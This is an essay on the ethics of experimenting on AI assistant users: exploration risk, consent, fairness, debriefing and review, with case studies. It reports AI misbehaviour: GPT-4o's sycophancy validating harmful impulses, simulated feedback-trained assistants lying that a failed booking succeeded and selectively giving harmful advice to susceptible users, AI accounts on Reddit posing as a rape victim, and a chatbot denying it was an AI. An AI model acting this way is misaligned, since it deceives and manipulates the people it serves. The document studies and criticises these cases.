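Suppose each personal question carries a 1-in-100,000 chance of causing serious distress. This figure is invented, but nobody has a real one. A tenant with one eligible conversation a day would get four or five personal questions a year, for an annual risk of about 1 in 22,000. The assistant asks 12,500 personal questions a day, so there would be about 46 cases of serious distress a year.

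The minimal-risk test concerns the risk to each subject, and an IRB could reasonably find that 1 in 22,000 passes. Beneficence also requires the company to consider the total harm and ask whether the knowledge is worth 46 people's distress. It might be worth it until the company has its ranking, but is very unlikely to be afterwards.

The company might hope to notice the problem and stop, but some tenants become seriously distressed whatever the assistant does. Suppose this happens in 10 of every 100,000 conversations, and the personal question raises it to 11. The number of conversations with the question that the company needs in order to detect the difference is roughly

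n = (1.96√p₀ + 0.84√p₁)² ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²

where p₀ is 0.00010 and p₁ is 0.00011. The constants 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of spotting a real effect. The formula assumes a comparison group so large that its rate is known almost exactly, which is about right here because the leading move gets 962,500 conversations a day. The answer is about 8 million conversations, or 650 days. By then the question would have seriously distressed about 80 people.

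Other designs would find the effect sooner, but at a greater human cost:

| Design | Personal questions a day | Extra cases a day | Days needed to detect them | Extra cases by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-move policy | 12,500 | 0.125 | 650 | 80 |
| A/B test, 10% against 10% | 100,000 | 1 | 165 | 165 |
| A/B test, half against half | 500,000 | 5 | 33 | 165 |
| Launch to everyone | 1,000,000 | 10 | No comparison group | Unknown |

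A normal two-week A/B test with 10% of users in each group would produce about 14 extra cases, probably without triggering an alarm. The company could compare distress before and after a launch, but a change in the season or the news could easily hide a difference of one in 100,000.

Meta's experiment with heart reactions shows how hard this is in practice. Even with a million prompts for each version, the 9.7% rise that Han and colleagues found in the moderate version was barely statistically significant. The plausible range was about 1 to 19 extra hearts per 100,000 messages. A rise in distress from 10 to 11 is proportionally about the same, but distress is ten times rarer than a heart. People also tap hearts inside the app but may become distressed after closing it. If the company recorded only half the cases, the 650 days would become about three and a half years.

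Monitoring works much better for large effects. If the personal question doubled the rate of serious distress, the company could find out in about eight days.

Thompson sampling would prevent most of the harm in this example by quickly dropping the personal question, but only because the question leads to fewer accepted letters. If the question had led to more, the algorithm would have moved towards asking everyone, which would cause ten cases of distress a day, because the reward doesn't include distress.

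### What OpenAI's test missed in April 2025

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o made the model markedly more sycophantic. It flattered people and told them what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

Engineers had combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including an additional training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

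*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reconstructs the decision from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. OpenAI narrowed many candidate versions to a handful and gave them to some users in an A/B test. Users preferred the responses of the winning version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

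The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone then tried HH and thought it felt off. It did too much to keep conversations going and validated people in over-the-top language. Staff set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem. But OpenAI had no sycophancy test among its release checks, and its other evaluations generally looked good. It put the favourable numbers ahead of some testers' misgivings.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained immediately. When one mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI admitted that launching the update had been "the wrong call". It had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to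 be subtle.

The version OpenAI restored, known as GG, had been out since late March and was also sycophantic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said publicly that the last couple of updates had this fault. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept GG because it didn't want to lose improvements in maths, science and coding. They found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died.

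The A/B test reached few users, and HH was generally available for only a few days, so these cases can't be blamed on the test or specifically on HH. Altman had begun receiving strange emails from enthralled users in March. The 50 cases, among hundreds of millions of users, also don't establish how many crises ChatGPT caused. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, but some of them would have been ill anyway.

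The episode is still a strong warning against trusting a test's metrics. The change in HH's behaviour showed up in the A/B test as a success because people came back more often. Since the test compared whole models, it couldn't separate the effect of flattery from that of better memory, or of questions that kept people talking. The testers who simply talked to the model got a more accurate picture of its behaviour.

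The HH case is an equally strong warning against launching without a test. The known harm followed general release, when a model could reach everyone within two days. OpenAI had run several kinds of checks on HH and still misjudged it, and a company that had run none would have known even less. Meyer could fairly cite this in support of small experiments, as long as someone looks at more than the numerical results.

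A bandit algorithm rewarded for users returning the next day would have shifted traffic towards HH automatically. That would have been worse in one respect, because there would have been no launch meeting where the testers' doubts could affect the decision.

OpenAI promised afterwards to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good, and to consider an opt-in trial phase. It had been slower to act on its own research. Safety researchers who worked on the trial with Fang's team had suggested prompting people in very long sessions to take a break, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not act on the idea for months, partly because some colleagues considered the study too small. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which was less validating. By October, an internal memo had set a goal of raising daily users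 by 5% by the end of the year, so OpenAI was still under pressure to reward whatever brings people back.

### Can user feedback teach an assistant to manipulate people?

HH flattered everyone. An assistant that behaves well with most people but manipulates the few who are susceptible would be more worrying. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) produced such assistants in simulation. They took small open models already trained to be safe, had other language models play the users and give ratings, and repeatedly trained the assistants to earn better ratings.

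In one setting, the assistant had to book a ticket with a tool that failed. Simulated users gave bad ratings when they heard about the error, so the assistant learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. In another, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as return to drugs, and rewarded it for agreeing, so it learned to encourage them.

The team then made only 2% of the therapy users reward bad advice. The model learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions and gave them bad advice, while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. This also happened when the descriptions didn't explicitly call those users gullible. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity barely detected the change.

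The obvious remedies worked poorly. Mixing ordinary safety data into the training made the therapy model score better on the tests without making it much less harmful. When the team used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying about tickets and began talking people out of travelling instead.

The study's main weakness is that its users were simulated, and the team admits that some of the simulated ratings were unrealistic. The models were also far weaker than current ones. But the incentive would be the same with real users and stronger models, because training a system to get good ratings rewards any way of getting them. A 2% minority also hardly affects the averages that a company watches.

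Evidence from real users is consistent with part of this account. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, for exchanges that might distort people's beliefs or lead them to hand over value judgements and decisions they would want to make themselves. Severe cases occurred in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe cases received a thumbs-up more often than average. A company that trained on those ratings would reward some of the exchanges it should worry about most. However, people choose when to leave a rating, and the team measured the potential for harm, usually without being able to observe the harm itself.

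The same researchers found signs of severe vulnerability in about 1 in 300 conversations. If that rate held for the tenants, about 42 of the 12,500 personal questions each day would go to a severely vulnerable person.

Meta's researchers found that ratings also affect how often an assistant asks questions. Han and colleagues report that both models trained to earn hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. The one trained more aggressively for hearts scored 16% lower on helpfulness. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Nie and colleagues noticed that people tend to give a thumbs-up to the final answer rather than to an early clarifying question, so a model trained on thumbs-ups learns to avoid asking such questions. They concluded that predictions of users' reactions were unsuitable as a direct training reward and used them only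 to help select training examples.

So rewarding ratings would probably make the tenant's assistant ask too little, while rewarding long conversations could make it ask too much. *CogManip* (2026) tested something close to the second case by instructing models, without further training, to pursue goals such as prolonging the dialogue or increasing the user's dependence. These models tended to use emotional control. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 hardly changed, so the tendency isn't inevitable, but a model that resists an instruction may not resist months of training on a bad reward.

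*When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) suggests that identifying and protecting susceptible users won't be enough, because people's susceptibility depended on the wording and the situation as well as on who they were. Appeals to authority and emotion had the strongest effects, some of which lasted at least a week. A tenant who is usually sceptical may be easy to push the night before a hearing. Researchers are now trying to detect the targeting of susceptible users directly, as in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026).

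The four-move assistant has fewer ways to manipulate users than these systems, because it can't invent new things to say. It could single people out only if its policy used their circumstances, as the simulated therapist's did.

### Who bears the cost of exploration?

An exploration policy can concentrate its burden on one group without anyone choosing that group, which is a problem for Belmont's principle of justice.

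Small groups are at a disadvantage if the policy learns separately for each kind of user. Suppose it takes 3,000 trial conversations to find a group's best move. A group with 100,000 conversations a day gets through them in under an hour. A group with 100 a day, such as speakers of an uncommon language, spends a month as test subjects. Algorithms that favour uncertain options, such as Thompson sampling and OLIVIA, explore most where they have the least data, so new and unusual users get more than their share of the experiments. The simple 5% rule avoids this because it explores equally often with everyone.

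Pooling the data can also hurt a minority, as Raghavan and colleagues showed with an example loosely based on driving directions. When a standard algorithm serves only the minority, their total loss stays below a fixed amount however many users arrive. When it serves the majority too, the minority's loss grows with the square root of the number of users, so four times as many users means twice the loss. A small change to the example reverses the result, and the majority's data then helps the minority. The researchers proved that no algorithm can get the better outcome in both cases. If users are varied enough, however, the greedy algorithm, which never deliberately explores, almost eliminates the problem.

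A second mechanism puts the burden of testing on the users who lose least from each test. Suppose the personal question succeeds 40% of the time with everyone, while the best alternative succeeds 60% of the time with paying subscribers and 50% with free users, who get a weaker model. Trying the question lowers the chance of success by 20 percentage points for a subscriber and only 10 for a free user. An algorithm that minimises total regret will therefore test on free users, and subscribers will benefit from the results.

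Baek and Farias (2021), in *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining*, proved that this is generally true of the regret-minimising policies they studied, which take advantage of the most disadvantaged groups whenever they can. Their alternative borrows from the economist John Nash's theory of bargaining. It calculates each group's gain from sharing data, which is how much less regret the group suffers than it would if the system learned from that group alone. It then maximises the sum of the logarithms of these gains. The logarithm of a number near zero is a large negative number, so the policy can't leave any group with almost no gain.

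They applied both approaches to records of 5,700 patients who took warfarin, a blood thinner whose correct dose varies up to tenfold between people. They calculated how much regret each of three racial groups would bear while an algorithm learned the right doses:

| Group | Learning alone | Minimising total regret | Fair policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25.6 | 1.9 | 0.0 |
| B | 74.8 | 5.6 | 25.4 |
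| C | 78.6 | 71.1 | 54.0 |
| Total | 179.1 | 78.6 | 79.4 |

Under the supposedly optimal policy, group C bears 90% of the burden and gains little from sharing its data. The fair policy more than triples C's gain and raises total regret by only 1%, but group B does considerably worse. When Baek and Farias grouped the patients by age instead, the fair policy reduced the total gain by about 6%. These figures were calculated from old records rather than measured in a live trial, but they undermine the excuse that a fairer split would sacrifice too much of the total gain.

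*Optimal Learning in Fairness-Aware Contextual Bandits* (2026) compares individuals rather than groups. It requires that people in similar circumstances have similar chances of getting each move, so the policy can't switch abruptly from one move to another at a cut-off. One tenant couldn't have a 1% chance of being asked the personal question while another with a nearly identical dispute had a 90% chance. The drawback is that, near where the cut-off would have been, the policy must sometimes use a move with a slightly worse expected result.

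Nobody seems to have published figures on which users bear the burden of exploration in a general-purpose assistant. A company could easily produce them if it recorded selection probabilities, though it might need sensitive data to sort users into groups. Equal probabilities, which the CK-12 tutoring study used, would be a reasonable starting point. They don't guarantee an equal burden, because a question that mildly annoys one tenant may keep another awake. For the personal question, fairness to vulnerable tenants probably means asking them less often than everyone else, even if the company then learns less about what would help them.

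## What must users be told afterwards?

A tenant may go on believing that something in the conversation prompted the question about sleep unless the company later explains that its software chose the question at random. Such an explanation is called a debriefing, and investigators who withhold information from their subjects beforehand usually owe them one.

### When may investigators hold something back?

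Some studies fail if the subjects know everything about them. In the text that HHS publishes, the Belmont Report accepts incomplete disclosure only on three conditions:

1. The research can't achieve its goals without it.
2. The subjects face no undisclosed risks that are more than minimal.
3. The investigators have an adequate plan for debriefing the subjects, when appropriate, and for giving them the results.

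Under the Belmont Report, investigators may never hide a risk to get people to cooperate, and they must always answer direct questions about the research truthfully. They must also distinguish between disclosure that would "destroy or invalidate the research" and disclosure that would merely inconvenience them. In many cases, the report allows investigators to invite people into a study by telling them that some features will not be revealed until the end.

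The company may need to hide which of the four-move assistant's responses are random, because a tenant who knew might skip the sleep question for that reason alone.

A general notice is different because everyone sees it, whichever move they get. If it makes tenants warier and lowers every success rate by two percentage points, the gaps between the moves stay the same. The notice distorts the comparison only if it affects some moves more than others. If it made people suspicious of personal questions and lowered the success rate for those from 40% to 35%, the company would overestimate how much worse they are than an immediate answer, but it would still rank the moves correctly. To change the winner, the notice would have to reverse the five-point gap between answering at once and asking for clarification. And if the notice is permanent, the company needs to know how people react after seeing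 it.

The first condition probably lets the company hide individual draws but not the experiment itself. Extra work for engineers, bad publicity and the prospect that some tenants will refuse to take part are all inconveniences.

Under the second condition, the company would not have to disclose in advance the risk of a single, relevant question about sleep, but it would have to disclose the risk of nightly questions. The company fails the third condition if it never plans to tell anyone anything.

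### What do the rules on debriefing say?

The Common Rule does not generally require researchers to debrief subjects. One of its conditions for waiving consent concerns informing subjects afterwards, but it leaves much to the IRB's judgement. The exemption for benign behavioural interventions allows investigators to mislead subjects about a study's purpose only if the subjects agreed in advance to being unaware or misled.

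The American Psychological Association's ethics code is more demanding, though it binds psychologists, not software companies. Psychologists may deceive people only if the study's value justifies it and no effective nondeceptive alternative is feasible. They may not deceive anyone about research reasonably expected to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress. They must explain the deception as early as is feasible, preferably when the person's participation ends and no later than the end of data collection, and they must let the person withdraw their data.

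The code also covers studies without deception. Psychologists must promptly offer participants information about the study's nature, results and conclusions, and take reasonable steps to correct any misconceptions they know participants have. They may delay or withhold this information for scientific or humane reasons, but must then take measures to reduce the risk of harm.

For the tenant, the misconception matters most, because someone who thinks the assistant noticed signs of exhaustion in their messages may worry needlessly about how they come across.

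### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Researchers linked to the University of Zurich told people about an experiment only after it was over, which caused a public scandal. They ran it on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million users, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters who reconsider give a "delta" to the commenter who persuaded them.

The researchers' draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes how they used AI to write replies from November 2024 to March 2025. They randomly assigned each post to one of three conditions:

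- **Generic:** the AI saw only the post.
- **Personalised:** another model first read up to 100 of the poster's earlier posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics.
- **Community-aligned:** the replies came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas.

The software wrote 16 candidate replies to each post and chose one in a knockout tournament judged by a language model. An account posing as an ordinary user then posted the winner, typically after about 15 minutes. The researchers said they had checked every comment for harmful content.

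They replied to 1,061 posts, but excluded those that were later deleted, which left 478. The Decoder put the total at 1,783 AI comments.

| Source of the comment | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised AI | 18% | 13–25% |
| Generic AI | 17% | 12–23% |
| Community-aligned AI | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human users | 3% | 2–3% |

The researchers concluded that the AI was three to six times as persuasive as people. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because they didn't assign posts at random to human commenters and discarded more than half of the posts. The AI could also invent experiences to support its arguments. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the forum's moderators found accounts posing as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives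 Matter. The most intrusive part of the design was guessing people's personal characteristics, which made no detectable difference to how persuasive the AI was.

The draft says that the university's ethics committee approved the study, but Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* gives a less favourable account. A university researcher submitted the project in April 2024 as one of four studies. The committee called it "exceptionally challenging" and recommended that the researchers inform participants "as much as possible" and comply fully with Reddit's rules. The researchers did neither. The university told 404 Media that the committee's decisions weren't legally binding (*Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*).

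According to iAfrica, the researchers told the AI models in their instructions that the Reddit users had given informed consent and agreed to donate their data. If so, they knowingly gave the models a false assurance about consent.

The Week's *Secret AI experiment on Reddit accused of ethical violations* reported that the researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025. The moderators announced it to the forum in late April and listed the accounts involved, so posters could check whether any had replied to them. Posters couldn't learn from the list whether a model had guessed their ethnicity, or what it had guessed.

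The announcement drew about 1,500 comments. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist, called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action. According to the draft, no user ever raised concerns that AI might have written the comments, but a Reddit spokesperson told Research Live that the company had identified most of the accounts before the disclosure (*Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*).

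The moderators asked the university to stop publication. It replied that it had no power to do so, that the study yielded important insights and that "the risks (e.g. trauma etc.) are minimal". The principal investigator received a formal warning. The university later said that the lead researcher had left in September 2024, before the experiment began, and that the researchers were responsible. The researchers first defended the work as too important to give up, then apologised fully and decided not to publish. The ethics committee said it would review such studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities beforehand.

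The researchers argued that revealing the use of AI would have made the study unfeasible. That is plausible if it means labelling each comment, but it doesn't explain why they couldn't ask the moderators first. The moderators say they gladly help researchers who approach them in advance. They might well have refused this time, since the forum banned AI comments, but that doesn't excuse the researchers for not asking. The moderators also pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's data, without experimenting on the forum's users.

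### A hidden experiment that people had agreed to

Investigators can tell users that a study is taking place while keeping its details secret. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla recruited registered voters in three US states to use a chatbot the researchers had built (*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, 2026). After participants had used it normally for four weeks, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against each user's own view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the conversation offered a natural opening. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them also had a single, openly persuasive conversation at the end.

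Everyone had given informed consent at the start. The researchers told them how long the study would last, what it paid and that they might encounter persuasive information. The review boards at Yale and Columbia deemed the study exempt.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, those effects would have meant shifts of about 1 and 21 percentage points. The hidden version had few chances to work, because 40% of its users never saw the chatbot mention basic income. Velez and colleagues acknowledge that the warning may also have made people harder to persuade. But the warning didn't prevent the experiment, and most users seem not to have noticed much. On a five-point scale, the group with the hidden instruction agreed only 0.13 points more than the control group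 that the chatbot was trying to persuade them.

The people on ChangeMyView had asked for arguments against their views, so they expected attempts to persuade them. But they had not agreed to be research subjects, or to receive AI-generated replies written as if by a rape survivor.

Users who agreed in advance still need a debriefing. In an earlier test on the same platform, Velez and colleagues instructed the chatbot to give some users a one-sided account of social media as good for mental health and others a balanced account. The one-sided account shifted opinions by 0.17 standard deviations. About 0.10 remained three weeks later, although the researchers had removed the instruction by then, and the effect was no longer detectable after nine weeks. A debriefing that comes months later may therefore be too late to help people reconsider what a chatbot told them.

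### Revealing a chatbot's strategy in stages

A much smaller study tested how people react when they learn what a chatbot was trying to do. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (Yun, Taranova and Wang, 2026), 22 adults talked for about a month to "Day", a companion chatbot with two hidden strategies. Day either kept asking probing questions about the same subject or changed the subject often. The strategy depended on the date, so 18 of the participants experienced both.

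The participants had consented to talk to an AI that imitates human behaviour, but didn't know about the strategies. The researchers revealed them in a 40-minute interview:

1. Participants reread their conversations and picked out anything that struck them, before learning how Day worked.
2. They read anonymised excerpts from other people's conversations and looked for patterns.
3. They saw Day's psychological profile of them, its notes on how to talk to them, its stored memories and its goals for future conversations.

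Participants then received a full debriefing and could withdraw their data. Waiting until then to explain the study let the researchers record what they had believed before the explanation changed their memory of it.

All 22 participants saw their conversations differently afterwards, but they disagreed about whether it mattered. One concluded that "Day was the mastermind of our conversation". Another compared Day to a vacuum cleaner, which people can use without knowing how it works. A third would have preferred not to know, because they feared they would constantly look for hooks in what Day said. Twelve wanted to be able to set limits, such as telling Day to stop digging when they were tired.

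Yun and colleagues recommend "translucent design", in which users can look up the system's current strategy and change it when they want to. This seems sensible for the details of an experiment, but users need to be told that there is an experiment, because they can't ask to see something they don't know exists.

The participants were mostly young and educated, and each had a researcher to talk to. The four-move assistant asks 12,500 personal questions a day. Giving everyone who gets one the interview the participants had would take more than 8,000 hours a day.

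### Can a company debrief thousands of people?

Software can do it far more cheaply. Two researchers at MIT and Cornell built a free system that messages a study's participants and links to a page where they can see what data the study collected about them, ask for its removal and contact the ethics board. They tried it on two of their own studies:

| | Twitter study | Reddit study |
|---|---|---|
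| What it examined | Posting before and after a copyright notice | The effect of a private message to newcomers |
| People the team reached | 3,631 | 1,177 |
| People who logged in | 3 | 10 |
| People who opted out | 1 | 3 |

MIT's review board waived consent for the Twitter study but required a debriefing. The Reddit study took place in a forum about feminism, whose moderators helped design it and approved the final plan. The Zurich team failed to seek moderators' approval for its own study.

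Debriefing thousands of people is feasible, but very few of them may respond. Twitter's spam filter may have hidden some of the messages, and other people may have taken them for a scam, so the low numbers don't show that everyone else was content. The choice still had some value for those who saw it and did nothing. Another 22 people replied directly to the Reddit message, some to express gratitude and some to swear at the researchers. Many of the complaints were about the forum's moderators rather than the study.

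An AI company could probably do better, because it can show the explanation inside the assistant, so users don't need to log in to an unfamiliar website.

### What if the experiment never ends?

Both the Belmont Report and the psychologists' code assume that a study finishes. If data collection never ends, a duty to explain by the end of it has no deadline. The company therefore has to set its own deadline, for example by debriefing users every month even if the experiment continues.

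One explanation per random response would be unbearable for heavy users. Someone who has 20 eligible conversations a day would meet about 365 random draws a year under the 5% rule. A monthly summary is more practical, and for a lighter user it might look like this:

> In June, you had 31 conversations with this assistant. In two of them, it chose at random how to respond. On 9 June, it asked how your dispute had affected your sleep, though nothing you wrote had prompted the question. On 21 June, it answered you right away. We were testing which response leads people to accept a letter. People accepted the letter 60% of the time when it answered right away and 40% of the time when it asked a personal question, so we have stopped the personal questions. Until 31 July, you can remove your conversations from the results. After that, we can delete your messages, but not what the assistant has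 already learned from them.

The summary should link to the two conversations and offer to redo any letter that turned out badly. A debriefing can't help someone who missed a deadline in the meantime, so the experiment should still exclude urgent requests.

With Thompson sampling, every response comes from a random draw, so a count of random responses would be useless. The company could instead list the conversations in which the assistant used a move other than the one with the best record at the time.

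How much the company can delete depends on how the assistant learns. With Thompson sampling, if the personal question has 400 successes and a tenant withdraws one of them, the company can change the number to 399. But it can't undo the choices that the higher number already influenced. A language model trained on the tenant's conversation is harder to correct, because no single part of the model holds what it learned from one tenant. The sure way to remove that influence is to retrain the model without the conversation.

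The company could avoid most of this problem by training on a conversation only after the withdrawal deadline has passed. That would rule out rapid methods such as Cursor's five-hour training cycle.

Debriefing also creates a privacy risk. To tell a tenant what happened on 9 June, the company must keep a record that links the tenant to the random draw. It can limit the risk by storing only the date, the move and the result, and by deleting the link once the deadline has passed.

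### What if a user asks directly?

If the tenant asks, "Are you experimenting on me?", Belmont's rule requires a truthful answer. The assistant should say that the company tries out different responses and chooses some of them at random, and it should explain how to turn this off. Until the monthly summary, it may decline to say which responses were chosen at random, as long as it says that it is declining.

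"Why did you ask about my sleep?" is harder to answer. A language model can easily give a plausible reason, such as that lost sleep might strengthen the complaint, even though the question came from a random draw. The truthful answer reveals the draw and may make that conversation unusable for the experiment. The company can accept that loss. If 1% of the tenants who got a personal question asked why and the company left them out, the measured success rate would change by less than one percentage point.

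If separate software chooses the assistant's moves, the language model may have no information about the experiment and may deny it by mistake. Engineers have to put the facts in the model's instructions and check its answers when people ask about the experiment.

Both recent chatbot studies fell short here. When one participant asked how Day could eat pizza if it was an AI, Day denied being one. Its instructions to pose as a human encouraged this denial, which contradicted the consent form. In their social media test, Velez and colleagues instructed the chatbot never to disclose its objective. Participants had agreed to possible persuasion, but anyone who sincerely asked whether the chatbot was taking sides should have got an honest answer.

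### Can a debriefing do harm?

A company might object that tenants who never noticed anything would be happier not knowing. Some of Day's users enjoyed their conversations less, looking back. Sara Gilbert, research director of a Cornell lab that studies online communities, feared that people on ChangeMyView would no longer trust that they were talking to humans.

Keeping quiet about an experiment doesn't reliably preserve trust, though. The people who used Velez and colleagues' persuasive chatbot were slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it, even before anyone had told them about the hidden instruction. Reddit also detected most of the Zurich accounts, which suggests that users may learn of a secret experiment from someone else.

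Much of the anger in the Zurich case was about what the researchers had done. If tenants would be furious to learn that the assistant questioned them about their sleep to see what sells upgrades, the company should cancel the experiment rather than skip the debriefing.

The objection is stronger when the information could hurt the user. Day's profiles described one person's "deep-seated guilt" and another's self-doubt, and a stranger's software might be a bad way to learn such things about yourself. A tenant who confided in the assistant during a crisis could feel humiliated to read that the conversation began because of a random number. The psychologists' code allows investigators to delay or withhold information for humane reasons like these.

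The company can tell everyone the basic facts and let people choose whether to open the details. It should not send the summary to someone in a crisis, and anyone upset by it should be able to reach a human.

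## Who should review such an experiment, and what should they approve?

A company that writes its own consent notice, sets its own limits and decides what to tell users afterwards is judging its own work. In research, an IRB normally provides outside review, but its procedures suit studies that follow a fixed plan. Researchers typically report to the board once a year and need its approval before they change the protocol, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Research Ethics From the Inside* (2019).

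With Thompson sampling, the four-move assistant's odds can change after every conversation. A committee could approve the rule that produces these changes, but not each of a million changes a day. *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (Ghosh, Gullapalli and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction for health apps. Software may keep updating its estimates by a method that the researchers specified in advance, but changing the method creates a new version, which they must record. Several health trials have already worked this way.

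### Trials that learn as they go

Oralytics is an app that encourages people to brush their teeth properly. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial with 79 patients from dental clinics in Los Angeles. Each had a toothbrush with sensors and used the app for 70 days. Twice a day, a variant of Thompson sampling determined whether the app sent an encouraging message, and every Sunday the algorithm updated its estimates using all the patients' brushing data. An IRB at the University of California, Los Angeles, approved the protocol and the consent procedures.

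The National Institutes of Health funded the work and requires researchers to register such trials in advance. The team therefore designed the algorithm to run without improvised changes and specified what the system would do if something broke. The learning software went down twice, for 23 participants the first time and 24 the second, and their phones used a previously saved message schedule. A separate engineering fault ruined seven participants' data.

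The algorithm learned that an evening message helped people who had been brushing badly, had received few messages and hadn't opened the app the day before. It also learned that a morning message was ineffective for people who had already received several, had opened the app the day before and were brushing for almost the recommended time. A third pattern looked just as convincing on a graph but could have arisen by chance, because similar patterns appeared when the researchers reran the trial in simulations where messages made no difference in that situation. A company that acted on every apparent pattern in its assistant's data would sometimes act on noise.

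HeartSteps, an app that suggests short bouts of activity, used tighter limits. *Did we personalize?* (Ghosh, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed a trial in which 91 people with mildly raised blood pressure had five moments a day when the app might send a suggestion. The probability of sending one was fixed at 25% for the first week. After that, an algorithm set it for each person, but the researchers kept it between 20% and 80%. If the phone's sensors indicated that someone might be driving, the app sent nothing. The algorithm also took account of how many messages the person had recently received, because too many might do harm later.

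Of the 63 people with enough data, 17 seemed to benefit from suggestions in nearly all situations. None of 500 simulated trials in which suggestions had no effect produced that many, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

The newest results come from Google, and they matter most here because an AI company ran the experiment on users of its own product. *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hegde and colleagues, November 2026) reports a trial with 13,463 users of the Fitbit app. The researchers randomly assigned users to receive no extra messages, random messages, messages based on an initial survey, or messages chosen by a bandit algorithm. The bandit had 12 options, each combining one of six themes with one of two times of day. The messages came from a fixed library of about 155. Behavioural scientists wrote some of them and checked the rest, which a language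 model had drafted.

Advarra, an institutional review board (IRB) outside Google, approved the study, and all participants gave informed consent. The researchers retrained the model every week. They needed the IRB's approval to amend the protocol, unless the change was needed to remove an immediate hazard.

| Bandit group compared with | Extra steps a day, month 1 | Extra steps a day, month 2 |
|---|---|---|
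| No extra messages | 296 | 210 |
| Random messages | 218 | 147 (not significant) |
| Survey-based messages | 238 | 135 (not significant) |

The second month was the main test, so the evidence that learning beats random choice is weak. Only 7,711 people qualified for the analysis, and 86% of them were women. The researchers also registered the trial publicly only after the fact, which makes it harder for outsiders to check the results against the original plan. The trial is still a strong demonstration that review is possible. Google told thousands of users about an adaptive experiment, asked their permission, submitted the plan to an outside board and still got usable results.

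### What would a reviewer approve?

For the four-move assistant, a reviewer could approve something like this:

| Part of the policy | Approved terms |
|---|---|
| Moves | The four moves, with a fixed list of personal questions, each for a particular kind of dispute |
| Selection probabilities | At least 90% for an immediate answer, at most 5% for each of the two milder questions, and at most 1.5% for a personal question |
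| Personal questions | One per tenant and 1,000 in total, only for adults who have opted in |
| Exclusions | Urgent requests, anyone who seems to be in crisis, and questions about immigration status or relationships |
| Outcomes | Accepted letters as the reward, plus complaints, skipped questions, opt-outs and a survey the next day |
| Stopping | After 30 days, or immediately if a personal question appears to have caused serious distress |
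| Logs | Each move's probability, the move chosen, the data behind the choice and the software version |
| Fresh review | A new move, reward, group of users or language model, or any looser limit |

The limit of 1,000 personal questions protects tenants more than the 1.5% ceiling does. At the success rate used earlier, 1,000 trials would give a margin of error of about three percentage points, which is easily small enough to detect a 20-point gap. Under the original 5% rule, the assistant would ask 1,000 personal questions in under two hours and then continue. If volunteers account for 1% of conversations, or 10,000 a day, a 1.5% chance produces 150 personal questions a day, so the test takes about a week. The test exposes few people to rare harms, but it is too small to detect them.

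The health trials set a minimum probability as well as a maximum, and a reviewer shouldn't automatically copy the minimum. Liu, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance*, plan to keep probabilities between 10% and 90% in a forthcoming trial called ADAPT, so that the algorithm keeps exploring and statisticians can analyse the data afterwards. The minimum does little harm when the unwanted option is an unnecessary suggestion to take a walk. But a 10% minimum for the personal question across all the assistant's conversations would mean 100,000 such questions a day, even after the company knew that they worked badly. The reviewer should let that probability fall to zero.

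The same caution applies when the software fails. In both Oralytics and MiWaves, a trial of an app to reduce cannabis use among young adults, the backup plan for some failures was to send a message with 50% probability. If the four-move assistant similarly chose among its moves with equal odds during a failure, a quarter of the affected conversations would get a personal question. Its backup should be to answer immediately.

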